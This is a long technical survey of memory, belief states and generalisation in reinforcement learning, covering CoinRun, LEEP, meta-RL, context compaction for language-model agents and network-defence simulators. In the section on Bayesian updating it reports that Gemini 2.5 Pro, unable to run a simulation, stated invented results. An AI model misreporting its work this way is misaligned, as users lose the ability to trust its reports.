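Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 20,000 mazes and still found a sizeable gap between their performance on those mazes and on new ones. The number of training levels an agent needs to generalise varies a lot from game to game. In Mortar Mayhem, 1,000 seeds were enough for a recurrent agent.

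In CoinRun, a platform game whose screen shows everything the agent needs, an agent with the same image network and no memory scored 98.0 on 16,000 training levels and 97.8 on new ones. The two games differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to the LSTM. But Cobbe and colleagues also ran CoinRun without displaying the character's velocity, so the agent had to infer it using a frame stack or a recurrent network, and those agents generalised less well.

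### Memory that recognises the level

*Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran et al., 2020) explains how memory can widen the gap between performance on training levels and on new ones. In its model, the same sequence of actions in a training level always has the same outcome. An agent that cannot observe the full state needs its history to work out the current state. That history also reveals which training level it is in, for example the only one with two enemies before the first platform. From then on the agent can follow a memorised route.

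They compare this with speed-running, where a human player who has memorised a level takes a running jump because they know the landing spot is safe. They prove that with a finite set of levels, a policy based on the correct belief about the state can get less reward in training than one that also uses the identity of the level. Training for reward therefore encourages the memory to recognise levels. An agent that attacks simulated networks can memorise a network's layout in the same way, and memorisation may also be why a shorter memory did better on Hopper-Generalize.

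Bertran and colleagues tested this on CoinRun with 500 training levels and an LSTM. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin.

| Agent | Return on the 500 training levels | Return on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| plain | 9.74 | 7.47 |
| with a weight penalty and randomly masked images | 9.36 | 7.99 |
| with policies averaged over subsets of levels | 9.54 | 8.23 |
| trained on unlimited levels | 9.14 | 9.05 |

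The plain agent beat the agent trained on unlimited levels when both were tested on the plain agent's 500 training levels. It also reached the coin about 4.7 steps sooner, in episodes that last 45 to 50 steps, although the difference varied widely between levels.

The averaging agent in the third row has several policies, each trained on a different subset of the 500 levels, and all of them share one recurrent memory. In every training level, the agent acts on the average of these policies. It seldom makes a blind jump that is safe only in a few known levels, because most of the policies give that jump a low probability. The agent did worse on new levels when each policy gathered its own data instead.

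### The zookeeper

Bertran and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the agent's need for a history. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that a related difficulty arises even when the agent can see everything.

One example is a robot that feeds the otters in a zoo. It trains in some zoos and then has to find the otters in a new one. It can look through the enclosure windows until it sees otters, which works in 95% of all zoos, or it can read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where they live. With enough training, the robot learns to read every map in its training zoos perfectly. Using the map then works 100% of the time in those zoos, so a standard algorithm learns to use it.

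In a new zoo the robot may misread the map. If it reads 80% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows. But looking through the windows was second best in every training zoo, so training did not reward it. The map contains the full state, but the robot is uncertain what an unfamiliar map means. For an agent that has to act, this uncertainty has the same effect as a hidden state.

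### The epistemic POMDP

Suppose the agent starts with a prior $P(M)$ over the MDPs that its world might be. Bayes' rule combines this prior with the training data $D$ to give a posterior $P(M \mid D)$. For a contextual MDP, $M$ stands for the whole family of environments. The data show how these environments behave in the training contexts but leave some doubt about the others.

Each episode of the epistemic POMDP takes place in a single $M$, sampled from the posterior at the start. The agent sees the state $s_t$ at every step but never observes $M$ directly, so the POMDP's full state is the pair $(M, s_t)$.

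Ghosh and colleagues prove that if the prior is right, meaning that the true MDP really is a draw from $P(M)$, then

$$J_{\text{epistemic}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big] = \text{expected test return of } \pi.$$

The proof is short because both sides describe the same procedure: draw an MDP from the posterior, run the policy in it, and average the returns. The best policy for unseen environments is therefore the best policy for a particular POMDP, even if every environment in the family is fully observable.

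As in other POMDPs, the policy that generalises best generally needs memory, because the episode so far contains evidence about $M$. For example, a robot that opens the wrong enclosure learns that it misread the map. The best memoryless policy is generally stochastic, as is also familiar from POMDPs.

### A guessing game

Ghosh and colleagues turned image classification into a small test of this. The agent sees a picture of a garment and must name its category. A correct guess ends the episode, while a wrong one gives a reward of −1 and the agent guesses again with the same picture.

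Suppose the training data leave three possible labels for a new picture, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and there is no discounting. An agent with memory can try the labels from most to least probable, eliminating each wrong one. It makes no mistakes with probability 0.5, one with probability 0.3 and two with probability 0.2, so it expects $0.3 + 2 \times 0.2 = 0.7$ wrong guesses.

A memoryless agent has the same input at every step. If it picks label $y$ with probability $q_y$ each time and $y$ is correct, it makes $1/q_y - 1$ wrong guesses on average. Over all the labels, with probabilities $p_y$, it expects

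$$\sum_y \frac{p_y}{q_y} - 1$$

wrong guesses. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one label to another must make no difference, which requires $p_y/q_y^2$ to be equal for all labels. The best $q_y$ is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{p_y}$, which here means 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26.

| Rule | What it remembers | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| elimination, most probable label first | all failed guesses | 0.7 |
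| most probable label first, then uniformly random guesses | whether this is the first guess | 1.5 |
| random, in proportion to $\sqrt{p_y}$ | nothing | 1.90 |
| random, in proportion to $p_y$ | nothing | 2 |
| always the most probable label | nothing | infinite |

The last rule guesses correctly on the first try half the time and otherwise repeats the same wrong guess forever. It would be the best rule if the episode ended after one guess, which is why ordinary classification doesn't have this problem.

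Standard reinforcement learning also produces this. Ghosh and colleagues trained a Q-learning network on 10,000 pictures, and on new pictures it repeated the same label at every step. Poor exploration cannot be the cause, since the training data contained every label for every picture. Agents that followed the first two rules in the table scored the same as this network in training and better on new pictures.

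A recurrent network might not be enough by itself to make a policy work in new environments. Once an agent has memorised the training labels, its first guess during training is always right, so it gets no practice in making a second.

### Policies that are right almost everywhere

The loss from ignoring this uncertainty has no upper limit. In a variant of an example from the proofs, an agent is 99% sure that pressing a button always gives a reward of 1, and 1% sure that it always gives −200. Not pressing gives 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, always pressing is optimal in 99% of the possible worlds, but its expected return is $100 \times (0.99 - 2) = -101$. Pressing at random half the time gives about −50. An agent that remembers its rewards can press once and continue only if the reward was 1, for an expected return of $0.99 \times 100 - 0.01 \times 200 = 97$.

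Randomness helps at some choices and hurts at others. Suppose the agent makes ten choices between left and right, the goal is at the far left or the far right with equal probability, and a miss sends the agent back to the start. The best memoryless policy tosses a coin at the first choice and then keeps going the same way, and it reaches the goal on half of all attempts. If the agent tosses a coin at all ten choices, it succeeds on one attempt in 1,024. Even a 10% chance of reversing direction at each of the nine later choices lowers the success rate from 0.50 to 0.19.

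Cobbe and colleagues found that adding randomness to the policy or the environment improved scores on new CoinRun levels more than any of the standard remedies from supervised learning. The theory suggests why this can work, but it also implies that adding randomness can fail badly in a game where only a few decisions are uncertain.

### LEEP

Nobody can compute the posterior over possible games, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with an ensemble. Their algorithm, LEEP (linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP), draws several random samples from the training levels, with replacement, and each sample stands for one possible game. A sample as large as the original set of 200 levels contains about 127 different ones.

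LEEP trains one policy $\pi_i$ on each sample with PPO and adds a penalty to the loss for straying from the combined policy $\bar\pi$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi_i) = \mathcal{L}^{\text{PPO}}(\pi_i) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s)\,\big\|\,\bar\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big], \qquad \bar\pi(a \mid s) \propto \max_j \pi_j(a \mid s)$$

Only the combined policy $\bar\pi$ acts at test time. Because it uses the maximum, it gives substantial weight to any action that a single member favours. Suppose there are two actions, and three policies choose left with probability 0.97 while the fourth chooses right with probability 0.97. The combined policy then goes each way half the time, whereas a plain average would go left 73% of the time. Where all four agree, the combined policy does what they do.

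A lower bound on the combined policy's return in the approximate epistemic POMDP motivates the penalty. The bound is the members' average return minus a term that grows with their distance from $\bar\pi$. That term has a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so the bound guarantees little in practice.

Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four games from Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. Earlier work had found large gaps between scores on training levels and new levels in these four. They trained LEEP's four policies on 200 levels per game and gave plain PPO the same total experience, with five seeds each. On new levels, LEEP clearly beat PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it in BigFish. The gap between training and new levels was smaller for LEEP in all four games. With only 50 levels of Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell below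 that of an untrained random policy during training, but LEEP's did not.

An ensemble without the penalty and a version that averaged the policies instead of taking the maximum both did better than PPO but worse than LEEP. So having four networks doesn't explain all of LEEP's gain over PPO.

### Objections to the argument

The proposition assumes the right prior, which nobody has even for video games. LEEP uses the variation among training levels instead. If something never occurs in any of the 200 levels, the four policies may all make the same mistake about it, and the combined policy will then make that mistake with the same confidence.

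Four samples also approximate a distribution over worlds only crudely. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that better approximations may be hard to scale. LEEP's policies also have no memory. The paper argues that the best test-time policy generally learns from what happens during the episode, but LEEP's policies can only hedge by acting at random. In the guessing game, learning during the episode reduces the number of wrong guesses from 1.9 to 0.7.

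The best-supported objection is that some generalisation gaps come from perception. With 4,000 CoinRun training levels, Cobbe and colleagues raised the score on new levels from 78 to 96 by replacing a small image network with a larger one, without changing how the agent handled uncertainty. An agent that relies on background colour needs better features first, and in a recurrent agent a single odd frame can disturb many later decisions.

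A misread image is also a case of uncertainty about the environment, so this doesn't refute Ghosh and colleagues, but it changes which remedy is worth trying first. If better vision raised the zookeeper's success with new maps from 80% to 97%, reading the map would again beat looking through the windows. Better vision cannot help when the missing fact is invisible, such as the friction of a floor the robot has not yet walked on, so the agent has to find out by acting.

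### Memory that works out the environment

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many environments from a family to do well in each new one by learning about it while acting in it.

RL², which Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016, requires few new components. A recurrent policy receives the observation, its last action, the last reward and a flag for the end of an episode. It plays several episodes in a row in the same environment and resets its hidden vector to zero only when the environment changes. Training maximises the total return over the series, so the policy benefits from exploring in early episodes if that helps in later ones. The weights stay fixed at test time, and the policy learns about the new environment only by updating its hidden vector.

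VariBAD, from Zintgraf and colleagues, separates inferring the environment from choosing actions. A recurrent encoder reads the history and outputs the mean and variance of a short vector that describes the environment. A decoder is trained to predict rewards and next states from that vector, for both past and future steps. The mean and variance form a learned belief state, which represents what the environment is probably like and how uncertain that is. The policy receives this belief state along with the current state. In a comparison by Ni and colleagues, a well-tuned recurrent agent often did as well, which suggests that the explicit belief is not always necessary.

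If each picture's label in the guessing game were redrawn from the posterior for every training episode, a meta-learning agent could learn elimination, because wrong first guesses would keep occurring in training. A form of Thompson sampling that draws a plausible label, tries it and rules it out if it fails would do slightly worse, averaging 0.90 wrong guesses here against 0.7 for elimination. Ghosh and colleagues point out that Thompson sampling explores too thoroughly when only a single test episode counts.

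Bertran and colleagues want to keep the memory from identifying the level, whereas in meta-reinforcement learning the memory is meant to identify the environment. The two aims are compatible because they concern different facts. An agent that learns to estimate friction can use that skill in new environments, which also have friction, but learning to recognise training level 317 does not help it on a new level. Which of the two the memory learns depends on the number of training environments, since with a few hundred levels, recognising them is the easier way to earn reward.

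*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2025) tested memory on three simulated robots whose mass and damping varied without any sign in the observations. The agents learned from recorded data in which both properties were 0.5 or 1.5 times normal. At the normal values, which lie inside that range, an agent without memory matched a reference agent trained on full information on two of the three robots. At twice the normal values, it did worse than the reference agent on all three. An agent with a GRU that read 32 steps matched or beat the memoryless agent in every setting, and gained most outside the training range. At twice the normal values, it slightly beat the reference agent on two robots, which Jeen and colleagues attribute to poor data for the heavier robots. An agent that stacked the last four observations did worse than the memoryless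 agent in five of six settings.

### Preparing for the worst environment

Averaging over possible environments requires probabilities for them. One alternative is to ask for a policy that does acceptably in every environment on a list. Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, define a hidden-model POMDP as a finite set of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations but different transitions or rewards. One of them is the true environment, and it stays the same throughout. The agent maximises

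$$\min_{i} J_i(\pi),$$

the return of its policy $\pi$ in the worst member $i$ of the set.

In their example, a robot on a small grid has to reach an exit while wind sometimes blows it south. An obstacle stands in one of three places. The robot cannot see its position, only whether there is an obstacle in its current row. A policy that is optimal for one placement hits the obstacle at least once on average in another. The algorithm, rfPG, finds a controller with just two memory states whose worst-case penalty is equivalent to a collision probability of at most 2%. Like the counter in the tiger problem, the controller is a small table that lists what to do and which memory state to move to for each memory state and observation, but here the choices are probabilistic.

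rfPG alternates between two steps. A verification tool finds the POMDP in which the present controller does worst. It does not check them one by one, because it merges all the transitions that several POMDPs have in common. The algorithm then takes ten gradient steps to improve the controller in that POMDP. Improving one case can make another worse, so rfPG keeps the best controller it has found.

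Galesloot and colleagues gave four baselines and a restricted version of rfPG ten random POMDPs from each set, because the full sets were too large for the baselines. They then evaluated each controller on its worst case in the whole set. A score of 1 is what rfPG reached with access to the whole set:

| Benchmark | POMDPs in the set | Best baseline, from ten | rfPG, from ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles (10,2) | 81 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
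| Network | 140 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Avoid | 1,600 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Rover | about 6,000 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Obstacles (8,5) | about 12,000 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| DPM | about 131,000 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

The rfPG method beat simpler methods on the three largest sets of POMDPs. On Network and Avoid, simpler methods matched or beat it, and on Avoid it did better with ten POMDPs than with all 1,600. Every method had one hour, so searching for the worst-case POMDP may have left rfPG too little time to improve its controller. Choosing a POMDP at random instead made little difference on Network but gave much worse results on DPM.

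Optimising for the worst case can also sacrifice a lot of expected return. In the button example, the robust policy never presses because a single press could give −200, so it forgoes an expected return of 97 to avoid a 1% risk. That may be sensible if −200 means a wrecked robot. The method also needs an explicit model of every environment on the list, and the list has to include the true one. So far the results come from simulated problems with discrete states, as Galesloot notes in Robohub's *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (2025).

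### More states, more networks or more environments

If generating new environments is impractical, an agent can still learn more from the ones it has. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a cross-shaped grid whose goal is in the centre. Each of the four training contexts has a different starting arm and background colour. On the best paths, colour predicts the right move perfectly, so a PPO agent learned all four contexts but failed on a white background. An agent that had also practised from the other arms in every context could not rely on colour, and it generalised to the white background.

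Explore-Go starts each training episode with a random number of steps under a separate policy that only explores. The agent then acts normally from wherever it ended up and learns only from these later steps. When trained on 200 layouts of a grid with four rooms, both Q-learning and PPO did better on new layouts with Explore-Go, even though it uses some of the experience for exploration.

A Q-learning agent that explored throughout training covered more of the environment than one with Explore-Go but did worse on new layouts. Its value estimates were less accurate because it seldom followed its own best policy from the unusual states it had reached. Weltevrede and colleagues also tried Explore-Go with a recurrent agent in a first-person maze, clearing the agent's memory after the exploration phase. Explore-Go barely changed the agent's training score but significantly improved its performance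 from new starting points and with new goals. Varied starts probably also make it harder for an agent to recognise a level from its opening frames. Most of the tasks in the study consist of reaching a place, so the method's effect on other tasks is less clear.

In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) train $N$ new networks to imitate a trained agent, then average the networks' outputs. The agent observes no more than the networks do. They prove a two-term bound on the loss in new environments. One term shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$, and the other shrinks as the training data cover more of the variation between environments.

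Their first test was a robot arm that must reach a point from a shoulder position that can lie anywhere on a circle. All agents scored about 1.17 in training, averaged over 20 seeds:

| Training positions | Networks | Score at new positions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.11 |

Increasing the number of training positions from four to eight helped more than increasing the number of networks from one to a hundred. In a variant where the arm's pose also differed between the four contexts, adding demonstrations from other starting poses in the same contexts raised the score from 0.39 to 0.49.

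On the grid with four rooms, the teacher scored 0.92 on its training layouts and 0.74 on new ones. Ten students that learned from its behaviour at starting points produced by Explore-Go did significantly better than the teacher on new layouts. Collecting that data took about 12% more experience than the teacher's training. The theory assumes that a policy can act on the state alone, so it doesn't cover students that have to imitate a teacher's memory.

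## Language-model agents and their transcripts

Most agents that write software or search the web now run on a language model, which takes in a text and continues it. An ordinary program runs the model in a loop, first sending it a text with instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model outputs a tool call, such as a command to read a file. The program runs the command, adds the call and its output to the text, and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the model responds without calling a tool.

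A language-model agent's task is a POMDP. The hidden state includes the files the agent has not opened and whatever the user meant but didn't write. Tool calls are the actions, tool outputs are the observations, and the transcript is the history. The context window, the longest input the model accepts, sets the context length. The model's weights stay fixed during a task, so the agent can learn about the task only through the text, much as a trained RL² agent learns only through its hidden vector.

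Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, point out a weakness of a language-model policy that reads its history as text. Two histories can lead to the same belief but read differently, and the model may then act differently. In the tiger problem, for example, the reports "left" and "left, right, left" both give a probability of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left.

### What pretraining changes

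The recurrent agents in the T-maze start with random weights and have to learn from reward that the road sign matters. A language model has already been trained on text about road signs, test suites and file systems. In terms of the epistemic POMDP, pretraining supplies a prior over environments, so the agent needs less evidence to identify what kind of environment it is in.

Pretraining gives a language model general knowledge, but the model still has to remember what happened in the current episode. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) note in *Context Compaction Theory* that a task usually depends on things the model never saw in training, such as the current code, the agent's own edits and the tool outputs.

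### When the transcript outgrows the window

Long tasks can fill even a window of a million tokens, and performance suffers earlier. *Slipstream* (2026) cites accuracy losses of between 14% and 85% as inputs grow, even when all the relevant information is still there. The full transcript remains a sufficient statistic, but the model makes worse use of it. Agents therefore shorten what the model reads:

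| Method | What the model reads afterwards | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | the latest messages | anything older, however important |
| Summary | a short text, often with the last few turns | whatever the summariser left out |
| Notes in files | notes that the agent reopens | what it never wrote down or never reopens |
| Retrieval | stored passages that match a search | what the search misses |

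Truncating a transcript limits the agent to part of its history, as frame stacking does. This is sufficient only if that part contains everything that still matters. Some programs instead drop the outputs of old tool calls, which relies on a message's type to indicate whether the agent will need it again.

Coding agents usually shorten their transcripts by summarising them, which is called context compaction. When the transcript passes a threshold, OpenAI's Codex asks the model to summarise it and replaces the transcript with the summary. Each new summary builds on the previous one, so the agent is a recurrent policy whose hidden state is text rather than a vector. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that compaction removes 90% to 99% of the tokens and that the summary's contents become less stable as the transcript grows.

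Most agents keep the full transcript on disk, so they could write a fresh summary from it before every call. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that, with Claude Fable 5, turning 800,000 tokens into a 100,000-token summary would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes.

Notes and retrieval leave the old material in storage. MemGPT, described in *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026), lets the model move information between its context window and an outside store. The store can be a sufficient statistic, but the policy acts only on the window. Looking something up is therefore an information-gathering action that the agent needs a reason to take, and an agent that has lost all trace of a user's instruction has no reason to search for it.

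### How a summary loses the deciding fact

Tirmazi and colleagues give an example that shows the problem step by step:

1. A user asks Codex to fix a type error in a file.
2. The agent reads the file, finds the fault on line 42 and patches it.
3. It runs the tests, whose output is so long that it triggers a summary.
4. The summary retains the request and the patch but drops the details of a failed test.
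5. The agent has to choose its next action without knowing what failed.

Suppose the summary of an agent's transcript is "patched line 42 and ran the tests". The summary would be the same whether the tests passed or failed, so the agent cannot tell from it whether to stop or keep working. *KVMem* (2026) argues more generally that once two histories have the same summary, no later step can recover the difference from it. A sufficient summary must differ wherever the best later actions differ, but the summariser has to write it before it is clear what those actions will depend on.

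If an agent's summary of its transcript gets a test result wrong, the agent can run the tests again, so the mistake may take only one extra step to repair, but it cannot recover a remark the user made once in this way. The harm from a bad summary therefore depends partly on whether the agent can observe the lost information again.

*Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a real failure of this kind. A search agent had to combine four facts to reach the answer "Medusa mushroom", among them the mushroom genus *Agaricus* and the name Harryhausen, who made the effects for a 1981 film featuring Medusa. A summary made at a fixed interval dropped facts the agent had already verified, and the agent answered "Morel mushroom". This failure is hard to notice because the model fills the gap in its memory with a plausible guess from pretraining.

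Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the shortest summary of a transcript that keeps errors below a given rate is as long as the shortest message that does so in a known problem from communication theory. In that problem, one person holds the transcript and sends a single message to another, who then receives a question and must answer it from the message alone. If a transcript could contain any subset of $n$ items and the question may be about any of them, there are $2^n$ subsets to tell apart, so a summary must have $n$ bits to guarantee a correct answer.

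In one test, Anthropic's compaction service was given a set of 15,000 items and told that every later question would ask whether an item was in the set. The answers were close to random guessing. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such questions, did far better at the same size as the summary. A long list of arbitrary items is unusually hard to summarise in prose, and an agent with a file system could save the list instead. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on a summary to record, for example, which of thousands of files an agent has checked.

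### Training the summary on the task's reward

Gradients cannot pass through a text memory, so backpropagation through time does not apply. Researchers instead treat writing the summary as an action and train it by reinforcement learning on the final result.

In *MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025), the model rewrites an internal state at every turn. The new text merges the old state with the latest search result, and the program then deletes the older material. The reward is for correct answers, or for the right purchase in a simulated shop, with nothing extra for a short memory. Training used pairs of questions that the agent had to answer together, and the tests went up to sixteen. The table shows the average number of correct answers for models with 7 billion parameters:

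| Questions | Full transcript | Internal state, untrained | Internal state and retrieval, untrained | MEM1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 1.13 | 1.87 |
| 16 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 1.97 |

MEM1 got 1.97 answers right out of sixteen, while a model twice its size got 0.57 and needed nearly four times as many tokens at its peak. But 1.97 is only 12% of sixteen, and barely more than MEM1 got right with eight questions. Episodes were limited to 20 turns, which may have left too few searches for sixteen questions. Training also taught MEM1 to search, so the last column doesn't measure memory alone.

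MemAgent (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reads a long document in chunks of 5,000 tokens and overwrites a 1,024-token memory after each one. It is trained by reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer and applies that reward to every memory update in the run. The 14-billion-parameter version, trained on documents of about 60,000 tokens, was 80% accurate on documents of 7,000 tokens and 71% accurate on documents of 3.5 million, which took some 700 overwrites. The accuracy of a model of the same size with a nominal context window of a million tokens fell from 60% to zero by 896,000 tokens. Without reinforcement learning, the overwriting procedure lost much of its accuracy on long documents.

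MemAgent has a large advantage over a coding agent because the question is in its context window from the start, so it can choose what to store in memory based on that question.

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, train summaries for coding agents, which lack that advantage. When the window is nearly full, the model writes a summary and continues from it and the last two turns. The final reward for solving the task trains both the ordinary actions and the summaries. They decided against a separate reward for good summaries, because a hand-made measure might miss the details that matter later. These are the percentages of tasks solved by GLM-4.5-Air, with an 80,000-token window and up to three summaries per task:

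| Training | SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| before reinforcement learning | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| reinforcement learning without summaries | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| with summaries, but reward trains only the actions | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| reward trains actions and summaries | 66.4 | 26.2 |

Each score is the mean of three evaluation runs, with a standard deviation of up to 2.8 points. The two-point steps on the software tasks are therefore weak evidence, but the total gain of 6.6 points is clear. A smaller model gained 5.5 and 6.7 points on the two benchmarks. Summaries grew longer and more detailed during training when the reward covered them, and shorter when it did not. Z.AI has since used the method to train its GLM-5.2 model.

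### Where long tasks still fail for want of memory

The same study provides direct evidence that memory limits coding agents. When GLM-4.7-Flash took all the actions, changing the model that wrote the summaries raised the share of software tasks solved from 49.0% to 55.5%. Before reinforcement learning, GLM-4.5-Air did no better with a 160,000-token window and no summaries than with an 80,000-token window and summaries, so a longer transcript evidently does not guarantee better memory.

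Search agents show this more sharply. Li, Zhang and colleagues compared what happens when an agent shortens its transcript at 30% of the window. The figures are average accuracies on three sets of hard search questions:

| Rule | GLM-4.7-Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 | MiMo-V2-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep everything | 36.6 | 54.6 | 48.9 |
| delete everything | 38.2 | 57.5 | 52.1 |
| keep the last three turns | 41.2 | 59.6 | 55.4 |
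| summarise | 41.5 | 59.3 | 54.7 |
| SelfCompact | 46.4 | 63.9 | 59.2 |

Even deleting the whole transcript beat keeping all of it, partly because an agent that never shortens its transcript can run out of context window. Summarising at a fixed point did no better than keeping the last three turns. SelfCompact, the paper's own method, regularly asks the model whether it has just finished a part of the task, instead of waiting for the 30% mark. It requires quotations from the transcript as evidence and summarises only if the answer is yes. This added four to five points without training. GLM-4.7-Flash fell back to 41.0 when it could summarise at any time without those questions.

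Badly timed summaries also hurt accuracy in mathematics. When a small model summarised at fixed intervals, 40% of the answers that changed between right and wrong after a summary went from right to wrong. All of these models are open-weight, and the researchers expect that the leading systems may recognise a good moment to summarise without help.

### Keeping a belief beside the model

A designer who knows the transition and observation probabilities can replace the transcript with a computed belief. In Chattopadhayay and Halder's Belief-State Engine, a separate program runs the predict-and-correct update and gives the model a list of hidden states with their probabilities. The model uses this list to choose an action and never receives the transcript, so histories with the same belief produce the same input.

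In a test on 40 episodes of the tiger problem, each beginning with one report, a GPT-4o agent with the engine listened another 1.45 times on average and found the safe door in 38 episodes. Two other agents, one that saw only the latest report and one that kept its belief in prose, each opened a door at once and succeeded in 32. Waiting until one side leads by two reports would take about 1.7 listens after the first report and succeed 97% of the time.

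The improvement from 80% to 95% is uncertain, because a second run of the same set-up with 25 episodes succeeded only 84% of the time. On a larger task, a simulated attack on six machines, the differences in return were within the noise, and the agent with the prose belief had the highest average return. Chattopadhayay and Halder ran only three of their seven planned agents because of a limited budget, so the engine's advantage over an agent that reasons over its full transcript is unknown.

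### Do stated beliefs follow Bayes' rule?

An outside filter is worth adding only if the model cannot update its beliefs itself. One test is whether observations leave the model's beliefs unchanged on average, as they should. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Falck and colleagues in which language models failed this test on simple synthetic data. Another test compares the change in a model's log-odds between two hypotheses with the change Bayes' rule requires. By that measure, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pretrained models update more coherently.

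*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared models with an exact Bayesian agent. In one task, the model had to identify one of eight protein classes from up to six experiments. The prompt gave all the probabilities, and the names were invented so that pretraining could not help. When models answered without reasoning first, their final probability for the true class was at least 30 points lower than the Bayesian agent's. With reasoning, recent models came very close to the Bayesian agent, and one matched it throughout.

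In a harder version, the probabilities had no closed formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but could not run one, and reported invented results. Once it could execute Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian agent. A model with reasoning and code can therefore do much of what the Belief-State Engine does if it has the same probabilities, but outside such tests it usually has to estimate them.

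Filbry and colleagues also asked models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring above 90 and above 95. When they asked in separate conversations, the answers broke basic rules of probability in more than half the cases for almost every model and rule. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 in one case out of thirty. An agent that continues from a summary is in much the same position as one in a new conversation, since it can be consistent only with the probabilities in the summary. Filbry and colleagues therefore recommend that agents carry an explicit belief from one conversation to the next, even if the model does all the updating.

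## Agents that defend computer networks

In a POMDP for network defence, the hidden state records which machines an attacker has compromised, and the agent observes alerts and log entries. Some alerts are false, and an attack may trigger none. The agent's actions include analysing a machine, removing malware, restoring a machine from a clean image and blocking traffic. Restoring a healthy server interrupts its users, but leaving a compromised one alone lets the attacker spread to other machines.

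Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout*, use a small example in which a service runs on several copies, or replicas. At each step, a safe replica becomes compromised with probability 0.2, plus 0.2 for each compromised neighbour, and it stays compromised until the defender recovers it. With $i = 1$ for a compromised replica and $u = 1$ for recovering it, the cost of one step is

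$$w\,i\,(1-u) + u\,(1-i)$$

If $w = 2$ and the defender believes with probability $b$ that the replica is compromised, waiting has an expected cost of $2b$ and recovering has an expected cost of $1-b$. Recovery therefore has the lower immediate expected cost when $b$ exceeds one third, and it is worthwhile at a slightly lower belief because an ignored intrusion persists. If a lone replica is certainly safe now and the alerts are uninformative, the belief rises to 0.2 after one step and 0.36 after two, so the defender should then recover the replica without having seen any sign of an attack.

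### CybORG and the CAGE challenges

Researchers cannot train agents on live intrusions, so they use simulators, mainly CybORG (the Cyber Operations Research Gym). A working group from the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand built the CAGE challenges on it. CAGE 2 has one defender and 13 hosts in three subnets. According to *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), firewalls force the attacker to go from the user machines through the enterprise subnet to the operational server. The defender observes four bits per host, 52 in all, and has 145 actions. Of the two scripted attackers, B-line knows the layout and heads straight for the operational server, while Meander takes over one subnet at a time. CAGE 4 has five defenders, networks that change between episodes, and actions that last up to five steps. Scores in both challenges are normally negative, and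 closer to zero is better.

CAGE 2 shows the defender more than a real network would. Its default observation includes every attack action, as Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*. They consider it more realistic to detect a new user account 50% of the time, a new process 15% and a new session 5%, and found that such detection probabilities strongly affect an agent's performance. Success on CAGE 2 is therefore weak evidence that a defender could track an intruder whose actions mostly go undetected.

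### A record of unresolved alerts

CAGE 4 reports an alert only at the step when it occurs, so a defender without memory that is busy with one machine would lose track of alerts about the others. The agents in Singh, Rathbun and colleagues' *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024) add each alert to a record and delete it only after a recovery action has dealt with it. This record works like a running maximum with a rule for resetting entries.

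For agents trained with PPO, the record alone raised the reward by 12%. Adding malicious files to the observation raised it by another 42%, and adding attempts to access decoy services raised it by 11% more. The files appear only when an agent spends time analysing a host, so most of the improvement came from information that the agent had to gather.

Singh and colleagues' best defender, H-MARL Expert, uses a fixed rule to decide when to recover and when to investigate, and learned policies to choose the host and the exact action. It scored −129.5, compared with −179.8 for a single PPO policy with the same observations.

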